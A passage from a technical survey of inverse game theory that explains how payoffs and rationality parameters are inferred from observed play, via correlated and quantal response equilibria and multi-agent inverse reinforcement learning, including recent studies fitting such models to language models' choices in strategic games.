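Maximizing entropy can also select an equilibrium when the payoffs are known and there is no record of play. *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007) chooses the correlated equilibrium of a given game with the highest entropy. The solution has a similar exponential form, but with one nonnegative number for each deviation instead of a vector of weights. That number can be positive only if the player is indifferent between the recommended action and the alternative.

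In this equilibrium for the original crossing, only driver 1 goes in about a third of meetings, only driver 2 goes in about a third, and both stop in about a third. They crash in about one meeting in 300. Each driver's average payoff is 0, compared with one half under the traffic light. Given a record of meetings under the traffic light, the method of Waugh and colleagues would predict no crashes, because the record contains none.

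There is little evidence that players reach the highest-entropy equilibrium by themselves. In preliminary experiments by Ortiz and colleagues, low-regret learning algorithms didn't seem to settle on any particular correlated equilibrium. Maximizing entropy is therefore easier to justify as a cautious way to forecast play than as a description of how players behave. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* extends the maximum-entropy approach to games that unfold over time, still with known payoffs.

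### What the forecast leaves out

Waugh and colleagues assume that players are indifferent between their actual behavior and any other behavior with no more regret. This is false whenever players prefer one equilibrium to another. For example, each driver at the crossing prefers the equilibrium in which the other driver stops.

The resulting predictions can be badly wrong. Suppose driver 1 goes and driver 2 stops in all of a million recorded meetings. If the drivers share the same weights, the polytope contains every mixture of the two equilibria, and maximizing entropy gives the two equilibria equal probability. The method then predicts that driver 2 will go in half of future meetings. Separate weights for each driver would correct this forecast, but only by making it reproduce the recorded frequencies. The method can account for whatever decides which equilibrium the drivers play, such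 as a priority sign, only if the features represent it.

The method isn't guaranteed to recover the true payoffs either. Waugh and colleagues suggest averaging the vectors λ_f to estimate the weights, but they don't prove that this estimate approaches the true weights. In general it can't, because the traffic light example produces the same record, and therefore the same estimate, whether a crash lowers payoffs by 1 or 100.

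### Fitting the equilibrium along with the payoffs

In small games, an observer can estimate which equilibrium the players use together with their payoffs. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, do this for two players with two actions each. They use an earlier result that describes all the correlated equilibria of such a game as mixtures of at most five extreme ones. At the crossing, if a crash costs each driver ρ times the gain from going alone, the five are:

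- driver 1 always goes and driver 2 always stops
- driver 2 always goes and driver 1 always stops
- the randomized Nash equilibrium
- an equilibrium in which the drivers never both stop, and crash with probability 1/(1 + 2ρ)
- an equilibrium in which they never crash, and both stop with probability ρ/(2 + ρ)

With ρ = 100, the last two probabilities are 1 in 201 and 98%. The estimator finds the payoff weights and the shares of the five equilibria that make the recorded actions most likely. If driver 1 always goes in the recorded data, the estimator can assign a 100% share to the equilibrium in which driver 1 always goes. The method of Waugh and colleagues cannot do this with shared weights.

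This doesn't remove the ambiguity about payoffs. The traffic light is an even mixture of the two equilibria in which one driver always goes, and neither depends on ρ. Even a less regular record from a single game provides only three independent frequencies, while the estimator has four free shares and a payoff ratio for each driver. To narrow down the payoffs, the observer needs further restrictions or encounters with different features, such as cars arriving at different speeds.

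Aguirre Salazar and colleagues also propose a rival model that needs no coordinating signal. Each driver responds to the other's last action by choosing an action with probability proportional to exp(η uᵢ). The *precision* η measures how closely choices follow payoffs. When η is zero, drivers choose at random, and as it grows, their choices approach exact best responses. In the long run, play settles into a unique pattern in which the two drivers' choices are independent, so the model can't reproduce the coordination a traffic light provides. It can also make strange predictions. In the original crossing with η = 1, both drivers would go at once in about 18% of rounds, because each is likely to go after both have stopped.

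They tested both models in SUMO, a traffic simulator, with two cars approaching an intersection at right angles. The features included each car's time to the intersection and how close together the two would arrive. They compared the models with a method from *An inverse correlated equilibrium framework for utility learning in multiplayer, noncooperative settings* (Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues, 2013), which uses a linear program to find the payoff parameters consistent with a correlated equilibrium. This method is different from Waugh and colleagues' method, despite the similar name. Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues had tried it on five players of a mobile fitness game who had to weigh their privacy against rewards for exercise.

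When the simulated drivers' actions came from the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, the new estimator recovered the payoff weights with an average error of 0.017 after 2,000 observations, compared with 0.043 for the rival model and 0.111 for the linear program. In a separate test, the drivers followed a signal that specified their actions. The new estimator predicted 86.4% of actions correctly and the linear program 41.8%. Both tests used data from the type of equilibrium that the new estimator assumes.

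Without a signal, the correlated-equilibrium methods no longer fitted the drivers' behavior well. The rival model predicted 72.6% of actions correctly, whether the researchers fixed the precision at 1 for both drivers or estimated it. However, estimating it brought the predicted frequencies of joint actions closer to the observed ones. The researchers don't report the other methods' accuracy on these data, so it is unclear how much better the rival model was.

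## What can be learned from players who make mistakes?

A record of exact equilibrium play shows which actions are best but seldom by how much, because the players never choose a worse action. Players who make mistakes reveal more, provided that they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey built this idea into an equilibrium concept in 1995, the *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE). In a QRE, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, judging each action by its average payoff given how the others actually behave, mistakes included.

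### The logit form

Let vᵢ(a) be player i's average payoff from action a when the others follow their policies. McKelvey and Palfrey assume that the player chooses the action with the highest vᵢ(a) + εᵢ(a), where each εᵢ(a) is a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right, the choice probabilities take the *logit* form

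πᵢ(a) = exp(η vᵢ(a)) / Σ_b exp(η vᵢ(b)).

The precision η is the same as in the traffic experiment above. Some researchers use the temperature 1/η instead. In equilibrium, the formula holds for every player at once.

At the original crossing with η = 1, suppose driver 2 practically always stops. Driver 1 then gains 1 more by going than by waiting, and goes in 73% of meetings. Driver 2 would therefore lose about 73 on average by going, and does so with a probability of about e⁻⁷³. These policies form a logit QRE, and so do the same policies with the drivers swapped. In a third QRE, each driver stops 96% of the time, and they crash in about one meeting in 600, compared with one in 10,000 in the randomized Nash equilibrium.

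Allowing for mistakes does not by itself determine which equilibrium the players reach. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) proves that there is only one logit QRE if the players' combined cost matrix, added to its transpose, is positive semidefinite. An ordinary two-player matrix game meets this condition only if it is zero-sum. Yu and colleagues use the result to design tolls and subsidies that lead players to a desired equilibrium, rather than to estimate payoffs.

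The logit response is also an exact best response in a slightly different game. As Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out, it maximizes

Σ_a πᵢ(a) [η vᵢ(a) − log πᵢ(a)],

which is η times the average payoff plus the entropy of the player's policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each πᵢ(a) to the same constant gives the logit formula. A logit QRE is therefore a Nash equilibrium of an *entropy-regularized* game, in which players get a bonus for randomizing. In a zero-sum game, the bonus makes the problem strictly concave for one player and strictly convex for the other, which is why the equilibrium is unique.

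### Reading payoffs from choice frequencies

Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

log [πᵢ(a) / πᵢ(b)] = η [vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b)].

The observer can estimate the left side from how often the player chose each action. The right side is linear in the unknown payoffs, with the opponents' observed frequencies as weights. A player with n actions therefore provides n − 1 linear equations, whereas Nash equilibrium often gives only inequalities. The equations hold in every QRE, so the observer doesn't need to know which QRE the players reached.

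Take a zero-sum game in which the row player chooses top 60% of the time and bottom 40%, while the column player chooses left and right equally often. Let Q be the row player's payoff, and suppose η = 1. The two equations are

½ [Q(top, left) − Q(bottom, left)] + ½ [Q(top, right) − Q(bottom, right)] = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

0.6 [Q(top, left) − Q(top, right)] + 0.4 [Q(bottom, left) − Q(bottom, right)] = −log(0.5/0.5) = 0.

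Two equations can't determine four payoffs. Adding a constant to all four never matters, but one other quantity also stays free. The data determine how much better top is than bottom on average, but not how much better it is against left or against right. Both of these games fit exactly:

| Row player's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Game A, top | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Game A, bottom | 0 | 0 |
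| Game B, top | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| Game B, bottom | 1.91 | 0 |

The difference matters if the opponent changes. Against someone who always chose left, the row player would still choose top 60% of the time in game A, but only 23% of the time in game B.

The inferred payoffs also depend on η. If η were 2, the same frequencies would imply that top is better by only 0.203, and every other payoff difference would halve too. Predictions for a new opponent would stay the same, because only the product of η and the payoffs affects choices, but predictions about new incentives would change. Suppose a sponsor pays the row player of game A an extra 1 for choosing top. She would then choose top 80% of the time if η = 1, but 92% if η = 2 and the original payoffs are half as large. An observer who saw the response to such a payment could work out η.

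The method also works only if players actually make the mistakes, so small losses are much easier to measure than large ones. In the first QRE at the crossing, driver 1 waits in 27% of meetings, from which we can infer that going alone is worth 1 more than waiting. Driver 2 never goes in any record of realistic length. Even a million meetings would show only that the loss from a crash is more than about 18, although the true loss is 100.

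### Do people play this way?

QRE and Nash equilibrium give different predictions of how players respond to their own payoffs. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the choices match, and the column player wins 1 if they differ. If the row player's prize for two heads rises from 1 to 4, the row player still chooses heads half the time in the Nash equilibrium, because the row player's policy only has to keep the column player indifferent. The column player chooses heads less often, 20% of the time. In a logit QRE with η = 1, the row player chooses heads 72% of the time and the column player 39%.

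Selten and Chmura (2008) ran laboratory experiments on twelve games of this general type, each with two actions per player and no equilibrium unless players randomize. When Brunner, Camerer and Goeree reanalyzed the data in 2011 and corrected some errors, Nash equilibrium clearly fitted worst, while QRE and three rival theories fitted about equally well. The experiments are therefore better evidence against exact best responses than for the logit formula.

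Zhao and colleagues compared logit QRE with their own correlated version on the same twelve games. In a logit QRE, players randomize independently. The correlated version instead takes the joint distribution with the highest entropy among those that keep the gain from disobeying each recommendation within a tolerance. With the best-fitting tolerances, the correlated version came much closer to people's behavior than logit QRE did. It also fitted better on average in six of seven games with more actions, and in all 56 comparisons on three-player games.

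But the correlated version has a separate tolerance for every action of every player. In a two-player game with two actions each, that makes four tolerances fitted to only three independent frequencies, so a close fit to the same data is not surprising. Logit QRE did better when the researchers constructed joint behavior between people and AI models by treating their choices as independent.

There is also some evidence from higher stakes. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink et al., 2022) found that a version of QRE for sequential games does well at explaining contestants' choices on the television show *The Price Is Right*.

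### How much the assumed errors matter

In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved that QRE can explain any behavior in any one-shot game, even under fairly strong restrictions on the errors, because the observer can choose an error distribution to suit the data. A good fit may therefore be very weak evidence for QRE.

For example, suppose the row player loses 5 on average by choosing top instead of bottom, but still chooses top 60% of the time. This is a quantal response if the errors favor top by 6 in 60% of rounds and favor bottom by 9 in the rest. These errors average zero. Haile and colleagues had in mind experiments in which the payoffs are known. The problem is worse in an inverse game, where the payoffs are unknown, because an observer who allowed such errors could not tell from the 60% whether top is better or worse than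 bottom.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005), after an earlier version of the critique had circulated. They dropped the errors and put four conditions directly on choices. Every action has some chance of being chosen, the probabilities change continuously with payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. The last condition rules out the example above.

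These conditions make QRE testable, but they don't determine the size of a payoff difference. Regular QRE implies only that top is better, given the 60% alone. The 0.405 comes from the logit formula, and normally distributed errors with the same spread would give 0.46. The choice between these two distributions matters little with two actions and moderate frequencies, but it matters more for rare actions, whose frequencies depend on the tails of the error distribution.

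Another reply is to compare several games. If a player's errors have the same distribution in all of them, then choices must shift toward actions whose payoffs have risen:

Σ_a [π′(a) − π(a)] [v′(a) − v(a)] ≥ 0,

where the primes mark a second game. Similar inequalities apply to longer sequences of games. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum turned them into a statistical test in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019), which works for any error distribution that stays the same. On data from a series of matching pennies games, the test rejected QRE for the subjects taken together, but not for more than half of the subjects taken individually. An observer who pools many people and fits a single precision may therefore attribute differences between people to their payoffs.

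### Learning payoffs by solving the game repeatedly

Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, estimate payoffs in zero-sum games from observed actions. Their program starts with a guess, then repeatedly computes the logit QRE, measures how badly it predicts the actions, and adjusts the payoffs to reduce the error. Choosing the adjustment requires knowing how the equilibrium changes when a payoff changes slightly. The logit QRE of a zero-sum game is suitable because it moves smoothly, whereas a tiny change in payoffs can make a Nash equilibrium jump.

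The derivative takes little extra computation. The program finds the equilibrium with Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a system of linear equations. Differentiating the equilibrium conditions gives a system with the same matrix, and solving this one extra system shows how each payoff affects the prediction error. The payoffs can also depend on outside conditions, such as the weather, through a neural network that the program trains at the same time.

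The same approach works for games with several moves and hidden information. In a simple poker game with 13 cards, each player has 2²⁶ complete plans, or about 67 million. Ling and colleagues instead describe a player by the probabilities of sequences of moves, which takes only 52 numbers. They prove that a suitable entropy bonus on these sequences gives the same behavior as the logit QRE of the full game.

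They tested the program on simulated players who followed a logit QRE:

- In rock, paper, scissors with unequal stakes that depended on two observed features, the estimates improved greatly with more data. With only about 200 observations, they could drift away from the truth.
- In poker with four cards, the program estimated how the deck was stacked. With real players, it would estimate the odds they believe in, which may differ from the true ones.
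- In a security game, a defender divided five guards between two targets, and each guard stopped an attack with probability one half. The program recovered the targets' values from the defender's choices alone.

Increasing the number of observations of rock, paper, scissors from 2,000 to 5,000 improved the predicted strategies but not the estimated stakes. The researchers had also fixed η at 1, the value used to generate the data. A matrix game in which the players have m and n actions has mn payoffs but only about m + n equations, so a program of this kind can recover the payoffs only if they depend on a few parameters.

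### When the equations have a single solution

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) state exactly when that is possible. They assume that η is known and that the game is zero-sum, with payoffs linear in d known features, Q(a, b) = θ · φ(a, b). The log ratios then give m + n − 2 linear equations in the d unknown weights θ. The weights are identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine them uniquely, if and only if the matrix of this system has rank d.

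In the example with top and bottom, suppose the payoff has two parts: θ₁ for choosing top, and θ₂ if the outcome is top-left or bottom-right. The equations become

θ₁ = 0.405 and 0.2 θ₂ = 0,

so only game A survives. The 0.2 is the difference between the row player's 60% and 40%. If the row player had chosen top and bottom equally often, it would have been zero, and no amount of data would have revealed θ₂. Small coefficients also magnify errors. If the column player happened to choose left in 51% of the recorded rounds instead of 50%, the estimate of θ₂ would be −0.2 instead of 0.

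The estimation itself takes two steps and doesn't require computing an equilibrium. The observer first counts how often the players chose each action, and then solves the equations by least squares. With N observed rounds, Liao and colleagues prove that the sum of squared errors in the payoff matrix is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

[m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)] / N.

The error itself therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of about 3.2.

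If the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues return a *confidence set* instead of one estimate. It contains every θ of limited length for which the squared errors in the equations sum to less than a threshold, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With a suitable threshold, the set contains all the feasible weights with high probability, and its Hausdorff distance from the true feasible set falls in proportion to 1/√N. The threshold has to be large if players choose some action very rarely, because a small error in a tiny frequency causes a large error in its logarithm.

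In simulations with between 1,000 and a million rounds, the error fell at about the predicted rate when two features determined the payoffs. With six features that the data could not separate, the estimated payoffs didn't approach the true payoffs, but the QRE they implied did approach the true QRE.

Liao and colleagues extend the method to zero-sum Markov games. The observer now uses the log ratios in each state to infer the value of a joint action, including its future consequences, then subtracts the expected future value to get the reward. This requires estimating the transition probabilities as well. In a simulated game with four states and six steps, increasing the number of observed episodes from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the error in the predicted policies by a factor of 2.9, close to the theoretical 3.2. The error in the rewards fell only by a factor of 1.7. Rewards are even less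 determined in general-sum Markov games, because each player has a separate reward function.

### Estimating the precision as well

Liao and colleagues need to know η, but observers of real players rarely know it. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates η together with the payoffs. As in the worked example, a careful player in a low-stakes game behaves exactly like a careless player in a high-stakes one. To distinguish the two, Virk and colleagues assume that the length of the weight vector θ is known, for example 1.

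Least squares first gives the product ηθ, which has the direction of θ and length η. In the example above, ηθ is (0.405, 0), so θ is (1, 0) and η is 0.405. Virk and colleagues prove that this works if and only if the system has full rank and the players don't choose every action equally often. The errors in θ and the temperature shrink in proportion to √((m + n)/N), apart from constants and a logarithmic factor.

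They compared their method with that of Liao and colleagues in simulated games with ten actions per player, five features and a true temperature of 2. After 10,000 rounds, the average errors in θ were:

| Temperature | Error in θ |
|---|---|
| Estimated, with the length of θ known | 0.124 |
| Assumed to be 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Assumed to be 1 | 0.503 |
| Assumed to be 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors in the last two rows are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half or twice the true temperature halves or doubles every estimated weight. Since the true θ has length 1, this alone produces errors of 0.5 and 1. The new method avoids these errors because it uses the correct length of θ, which an observer is no more likely to know than the temperature.

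The relative weights don't depend on either assumption. In a separate test, Virk and colleagues ran their program with lengths between a tenth and ten times the true length. The estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, but the direction of θ stayed accurate. An analyst can thus infer from observed play that a player values speed twice as much as fuel, but needs other information, such as a known payment, to determine the absolute value of either.

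### Language models as players

Researchers have recently begun to fit these models to AI systems. Language models are well suited to this because an experimenter can give them the same decision thousands of times and vary the payoffs at will.

Language models depart from Nash equilibrium in one way that quantal response equilibrium (QRE) predicts. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports on six models that played matching pennies with unequal prizes and could reason before answering. In Nash equilibrium, the row player's choices should not respond to its own prize, so the slope relating the two should be zero. The estimated slopes were between 0.33 and 0.36, with standard errors of about 0.1. Other theories of imperfect play can also predict such a response. As column player, Gemini never chose left in two versions of the game, so the log ratio of its choice frequencies is infinite and no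 finite value of QRE's precision parameter fits exactly.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) estimates η for language models by maximum likelihood, with known payoffs. It treats each round of a repeated game as a separate game, so it does not compare its estimates with those for people. Comparing precisions also requires payoffs in the same units, since a precision of 2 with payoffs in dollars is equivalent to 0.02 with payoffs in cents. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a logit QRE with one precision for both players to several language models and to a panel of people. For one of the models, GPT-OSS, six of the games had more than one QRE at the fitted precision, so the prediction depended on where the computation started.

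These studies take the payoffs as given. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, also estimate what the models value. Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 played three games in which self-interest can conflict with the common good: paying into a public fund, contributing to prevent a shared loss, and harvesting a resource that can run out. If X is the model's own earnings, Y the partner's and E the effect on the environment, the researchers assume a payoff proportional to

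θ_m [(1 − θ_a) X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq |X − Y| + θ_env E.

They estimate these weights together with a precision and four other features of imperfect choice: discounting, short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action, and random lapses. Estimating them together matters because a model that contributes little may give little weight to its partner or may fail to look ahead. To separate payoffs from precision, they require θ_m + |θ_eq| + θ_env = 1, which serves the same purpose as Virk and colleagues' fixed length. The model knew the rule its partner, a program, followed, so the researchers did not have to assume an equilibrium or guess what the model expected.

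Without special instructions, all three language models gave their own and their partner's earnings about equal weight in standard questionnaires on social preferences, but in the games their weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero. A model fitted to the questionnaire answers consistently underpredicted the language model's earnings in the final round.

To check the estimates, Abels and colleagues then instructed the models to hold particular values. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. Models told to care only about their own earnings had an average estimated θ_a of 0.05, and those told to care only about their partner's had 0.93. But for models told to care only about the environment, the average estimated θ_env was 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.42 in the game about harvesting. Either the models followed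 the instruction less closely in the harvesting game, or the assumed form of the payoff fitted that game less well, and the estimates alone are not enough to determine which. Even so, parameters estimated in one game helped predict choices in the others.

Other work classifies how language models play without estimating payoffs or precision. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers on simulated players who followed one of four known strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. They used the best classifier to label the play of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. These labels describe a pattern of play but not the reason for it, since a player might copy the opponent's last move out of fairness or to increase its own payoff.

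Huynh and colleagues also multiplied all the payoffs by 0.1 and by 10, and found that cooperation changed with the stakes. If players chose exact best responses, this scaling should make no difference. Under a logit response with fixed precision η, multiplying the payoffs by 10 has the same effect as multiplying η by 10. Researchers could therefore also use such data to test whether a model's precision stays the same when the stakes change.

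## How are rewards recovered when a game unfolds over time?

In a Markov game an action may pay off only many steps later, so its immediate reward can't explain why an agent chose it. An observer who knows the policies and the transition probabilities can work out the later consequences. Let r̄ᵢ list agent i's average reward in each state under the observed policies, and let G be the matrix of transition probabilities that those policies produce. The values then satisfy Vᵢ = r̄ᵢ + γGVᵢ, which gives

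Vᵢ = (I − γG)⁻¹ r̄ᵢ,

where I is the identity matrix. If the agents take joint action a in state s and follow the observed policies afterwards, agent i can expect

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Both expressions are linear in the unknown rewards. The observer can therefore treat each state as a one-shot game with payoffs Qᵢ and write down the same kind of inequalities as before. Checking deviations at a single step is enough, because an agent who can't gain from any of these can't gain from a longer series of them either.

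Suppose driver 1 reaches the crossing together with driver 2, who always goes. Driver 1 waits one step, then goes. Let w be driver 1's reward for a step of waiting, t the reward for getting through and c the reward for crashing, with discount factor γ = 0.9. Waiting at first must be at least as good as going, so w + 0.9t ≥ c. Going at the second step must be at least as good as waiting again, so t ≥ w + 0.9t, or w ≤ 0.1t. Many values of w, t and c satisfy both inequalities, including zero for all three. The methods below differ in what they assume about the agents' joint behavior and in how they choose among the rewards that fit that behavior.

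### Opponents in a zero-sum game

The problem is simplest when a central controller chooses all the actions to maximize the agents' total reward, because the game is then a decision process in which each step's action combines the actions of all the agents. The method of Natarajan and colleagues (2010) is also for agents who cooperate. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, note that this method leaves out competition, and study zero-sum games instead.

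They assume that each agent plays a *minimax* policy, which maximizes the value the agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In a zero-sum game, two such policies form a Nash equilibrium. Because agent 1's reward is r and agent 2's is −r, one set of unknowns must satisfy both agents' conditions. In every state, no action of agent 1 may raise the average Q₁, and no action of agent 2 may lower it.

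To choose among the rewards that remain, Lin and colleagues use a Bayesian prior. Before looking at the record, the observer writes down a best guess μ for every reward and a covariance matrix Σ, which expresses how uncertain the guesses are and which rewards should move together. The likelihood of the observed policies is 1 if r meets the conditions and 0 if it doesn't. With a Gaussian prior, the most probable r is then the one that minimizes

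½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

subject to the inequalities, which is a convex quadratic program. The record only rules rewards out, and the prior decides between the rest. With a best guess of zero everywhere, the program would simply return zero.

One test of this method used a simulated soccer game with 20 squares and 800 states. Players can move, dribble or shoot, and a shot's chance of success depends on the shooter's position. The observer knew both players' exact policies and had to infer these chances. The weak version of the best guess included only the idea that having the ball is good, while the strong version also included the locations of the goals. The weak covariance encoded no relationship between rewards. The strong covariance encoded the assumptions that the reward for a shot depends only on the shooter's position and that all of a player's other actions in a given state earn the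 same reward.

The researchers then changed how often a collision makes a player lose the ball, and had a player using the estimated rewards compete against one who knew the true rewards. Among games that had a winner, the last column of the table shows the share won by the player using the estimated rewards.

| Best guess | Covariance | Error in the chances of scoring | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
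| Weak | Weak | 0.45 | 0% |
| Strong | Weak | 0.21 | 38% |
| Weak | Strong | 0.07 | 50% |
| Strong | Strong | 0.03 | 49% |

A player who moved at random won 23% of games, more than one using the rewards recovered with the weakest prior. Knowing which rewards to group together mattered more than guessing their sizes, because it replaced thousands of separate unknowns with a few. The observed play barely constrained some rewards. When players seldom lost the ball in collisions, both dribbled to the goal instead of shooting, so their play gave little information about how well they could shoot.

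In *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) also tried a single-agent method that treats the opponent as part of the environment. A player using the multi-agent rewards won 62% to 100% of decided games against a player using the single-agent rewards. The single-agent method uses only one player's conditions. It also averages each reward over what the opponent did, so its rewards can mislead a player once the opponent changes policy.

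### Five kinds of behavior in general-sum games

Because equilibria outside zero-sum games can differ in value, Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, work out the conditions for five assumptions about how two agents behave:

| Assumption | Definition | Conditions in each state |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | The agents maximize their total value | No joint action has a higher Q₁ + Q₂ |
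| Adversarial equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which neither agent suffers if the other deviates | Nash conditions, and no deviation by one agent lowers the other's average Q |
| Coordination equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium that gives both agents the most they could get | Nash conditions, and no joint action has a higher Q₁ or a higher Q₂ |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The correlated equilibrium with the highest total value | Correlated-equilibrium conditions |
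| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | The Nash equilibrium with the highest total value | Nash conditions |

The cooperative strategy is the central-controller case. Its conditions involve only the sum of the two rewards, so no amount of data could show how the agents divide it. A standard example of a coordination equilibrium is two hunters hunting a stag together, which gives them 2 each, the most either can get. If both hunt hares, they get 1 each. At the crossing, the equilibrium in which only driver 1 goes is not adversarial, because driver 1 would suffer if driver 2 went too. It isn't a coordination equilibrium either, because driver 2 would rather be the one who goes.

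For the first three assumptions, the observer can add a Gaussian prior and solve a quadratic program as before. The two utilitarian equilibria are harder because their definitions compare the observed equilibrium with all the others, which depend on the unknown rewards. Lin and colleagues approximate this comparison with a linear program. It favors rewards that give the observed behavior a high total value and leave little to gain, in total, from switching to a different joint action for one step. A further penalty keeps most rewards at zero. The approximation makes the observed equilibrium more likely to be the best one but doesn't ensure it. Lin and colleagues also describe both utilitarian equilibria as unique, but they aren't in the crossing example, where the total payoff is 1 whichever driver goes.

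In simulations of two agents finding their way home on a grid, Lin and colleagues' programs had normalized errors of at most 0.026, compared with 0.06 to 0.41 for a single-agent method and an earlier method that infers each agent's rewards separately. But the researchers told their programs which of the five assumptions was true. They argue that an observer has to know this in advance, because the actions don't reveal it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how accurate the programs would be under a wrong assumption.

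Making a weaker assumption can be a precaution that sacrifices little performance. In a similar soccer game, the researchers assumed an adversarial equilibrium without specifying in the program that the game was zero-sum. With the strong covariance and a reasonable best guess, a player using the estimated rewards won about as often as it lost against one using the true rewards.

### One agent at a time

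Despite the poor showing of single-agent methods in these tests, there are conditions under which treating the agents separately is justified. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set them out for the following procedure:

1. Estimate every agent's policy from the record.
2. Choose an agent i and hold the others' policies fixed, which leaves agent i with an ordinary decision process.
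3. Apply single-agent inverse reinforcement learning to agent i's behavior.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other agents.

No step requires computing an equilibrium, and the game may have any number of them.

The method used in step 3 determines whether the combined rewards explain the joint behavior. Fu and colleagues require that a policy optimized for the inferred reward earns within ε of the observed policy under every reward function considered. The inferred reward is one of these functions, so the observed policy must earn within ε of the best possible value under it. If this holds for every agent, nobody can gain more than ε by deviating alone, and the observed policies are an approximate Nash equilibrium of the combined rewards. A reward of zero fails the requirement because a policy that is optimal for it may earn much less than the observed policy under another reward function.

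One-shot games also have a guarantee in the other direction. If N agents optimize their inferred rewards, their new policies have at most 2Nε more regret than the observed ones under any payoffs, including the true ones. The proof doesn't cover most Markov games, in which each agent's actions affect the states that the others reach. Mistakes in step 1 can also build up over time, adding at most 2Nc·r_max/(1 − γ)² to the error, where r_max is the largest reward and c is the largest error in any agent's estimated action probabilities. With two agents, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, this bound is 4, while the highest possible value is 10.

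Fu and colleagues tested the procedure on Keep-Away, a physics-based game in which one agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. The new policies had a regret of about 0.07 under the true rewards, compared with 0.01 for the demonstrations and 41 for random behavior. This is a good result for a game that the stronger guarantee doesn't cover. But the first agent's total reward was −6.5, compared with −3.8 in the demonstrations. Copying the recorded actions did better on both measures, with a reward of −3.9 and a regret of 0.03, so the test provides little evidence about whether the inferred rewards add anything to imitation.

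The recovered rewards can also fit an equilibrium without capturing how each player's payoff depends on what the other does. In *chicken*, a version of the crossing, Fu and colleagues recorded one driver swerving and the other going straight. The procedure inferred that the driver who went straight gets 0.27 for going straight and −0.23 for swerving, whatever the other driver does. Because the recorded drivers never both went straight, the procedure could not infer that going straight is a bad idea when the other driver does the same.

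They therefore define a stricter standard, *player-agnostic rationality*. For every agent and every policy the others might adopt, the highest value under the inferred reward must be within ε of the highest value under the true reward. The chicken rewards fail this test. However, the definition compares values, not actions, so some serious errors pass. A reward of 1 for going and 0 for stopping has the same maximum as a reward of 0 for going and 1 for stopping, but they imply opposite behavior.

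One way to meet the standard is to observe the same agent against different opponents. Another is to study games whose rules leave little to infer. In an auction, the observer knows that the winner gets the item and pays a price, so the main unknown is how much each bidder values it. Under mild assumptions, equilibrium bids determine these valuations. Fu and colleagues recovered accurate valuations in simulations of first-price, second-price and generalized second-price auctions, the last of which is a common format for selling online advertisements. The resulting rewards carried over to new settings.

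### Parameters against deviations

Goktas and colleagues infer all the agents' rewards together, also without computing an equilibrium. If θ stands for the unknown parameters of the rewards and π† for the observed policies, they solve

min_θ max_π Σᵢ [uᵢ(πᵢ, π†₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(π†; θ)],

where uᵢ is agent i's expected value at the start of the game. The maximum is the agents' total regret, and the minimization looks for parameters that make it as small as possible. If any parameters make π† a Nash equilibrium, the solutions are exactly the parameters that do.

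The algorithm starts with guesses for θ and the deviations. At each step it moves θ a little in the direction that lowers the total gain and the deviations a little in the direction that raises it. If a step leaves the permitted range, the algorithm returns to the nearest permitted point. The final estimate is the average of θ over all steps.

To find these directions, the algorithm needs an *oracle*, a routine that returns payoffs and their derivatives. In a simple one-shot game, the oracle can be exact. For a Markov game, Goktas and colleagues use a simulator that plays out random histories and returns the rewards and transition probabilities along with their derivatives. Someone who has only a recording of the agents would have to build such a simulator before running the algorithm.

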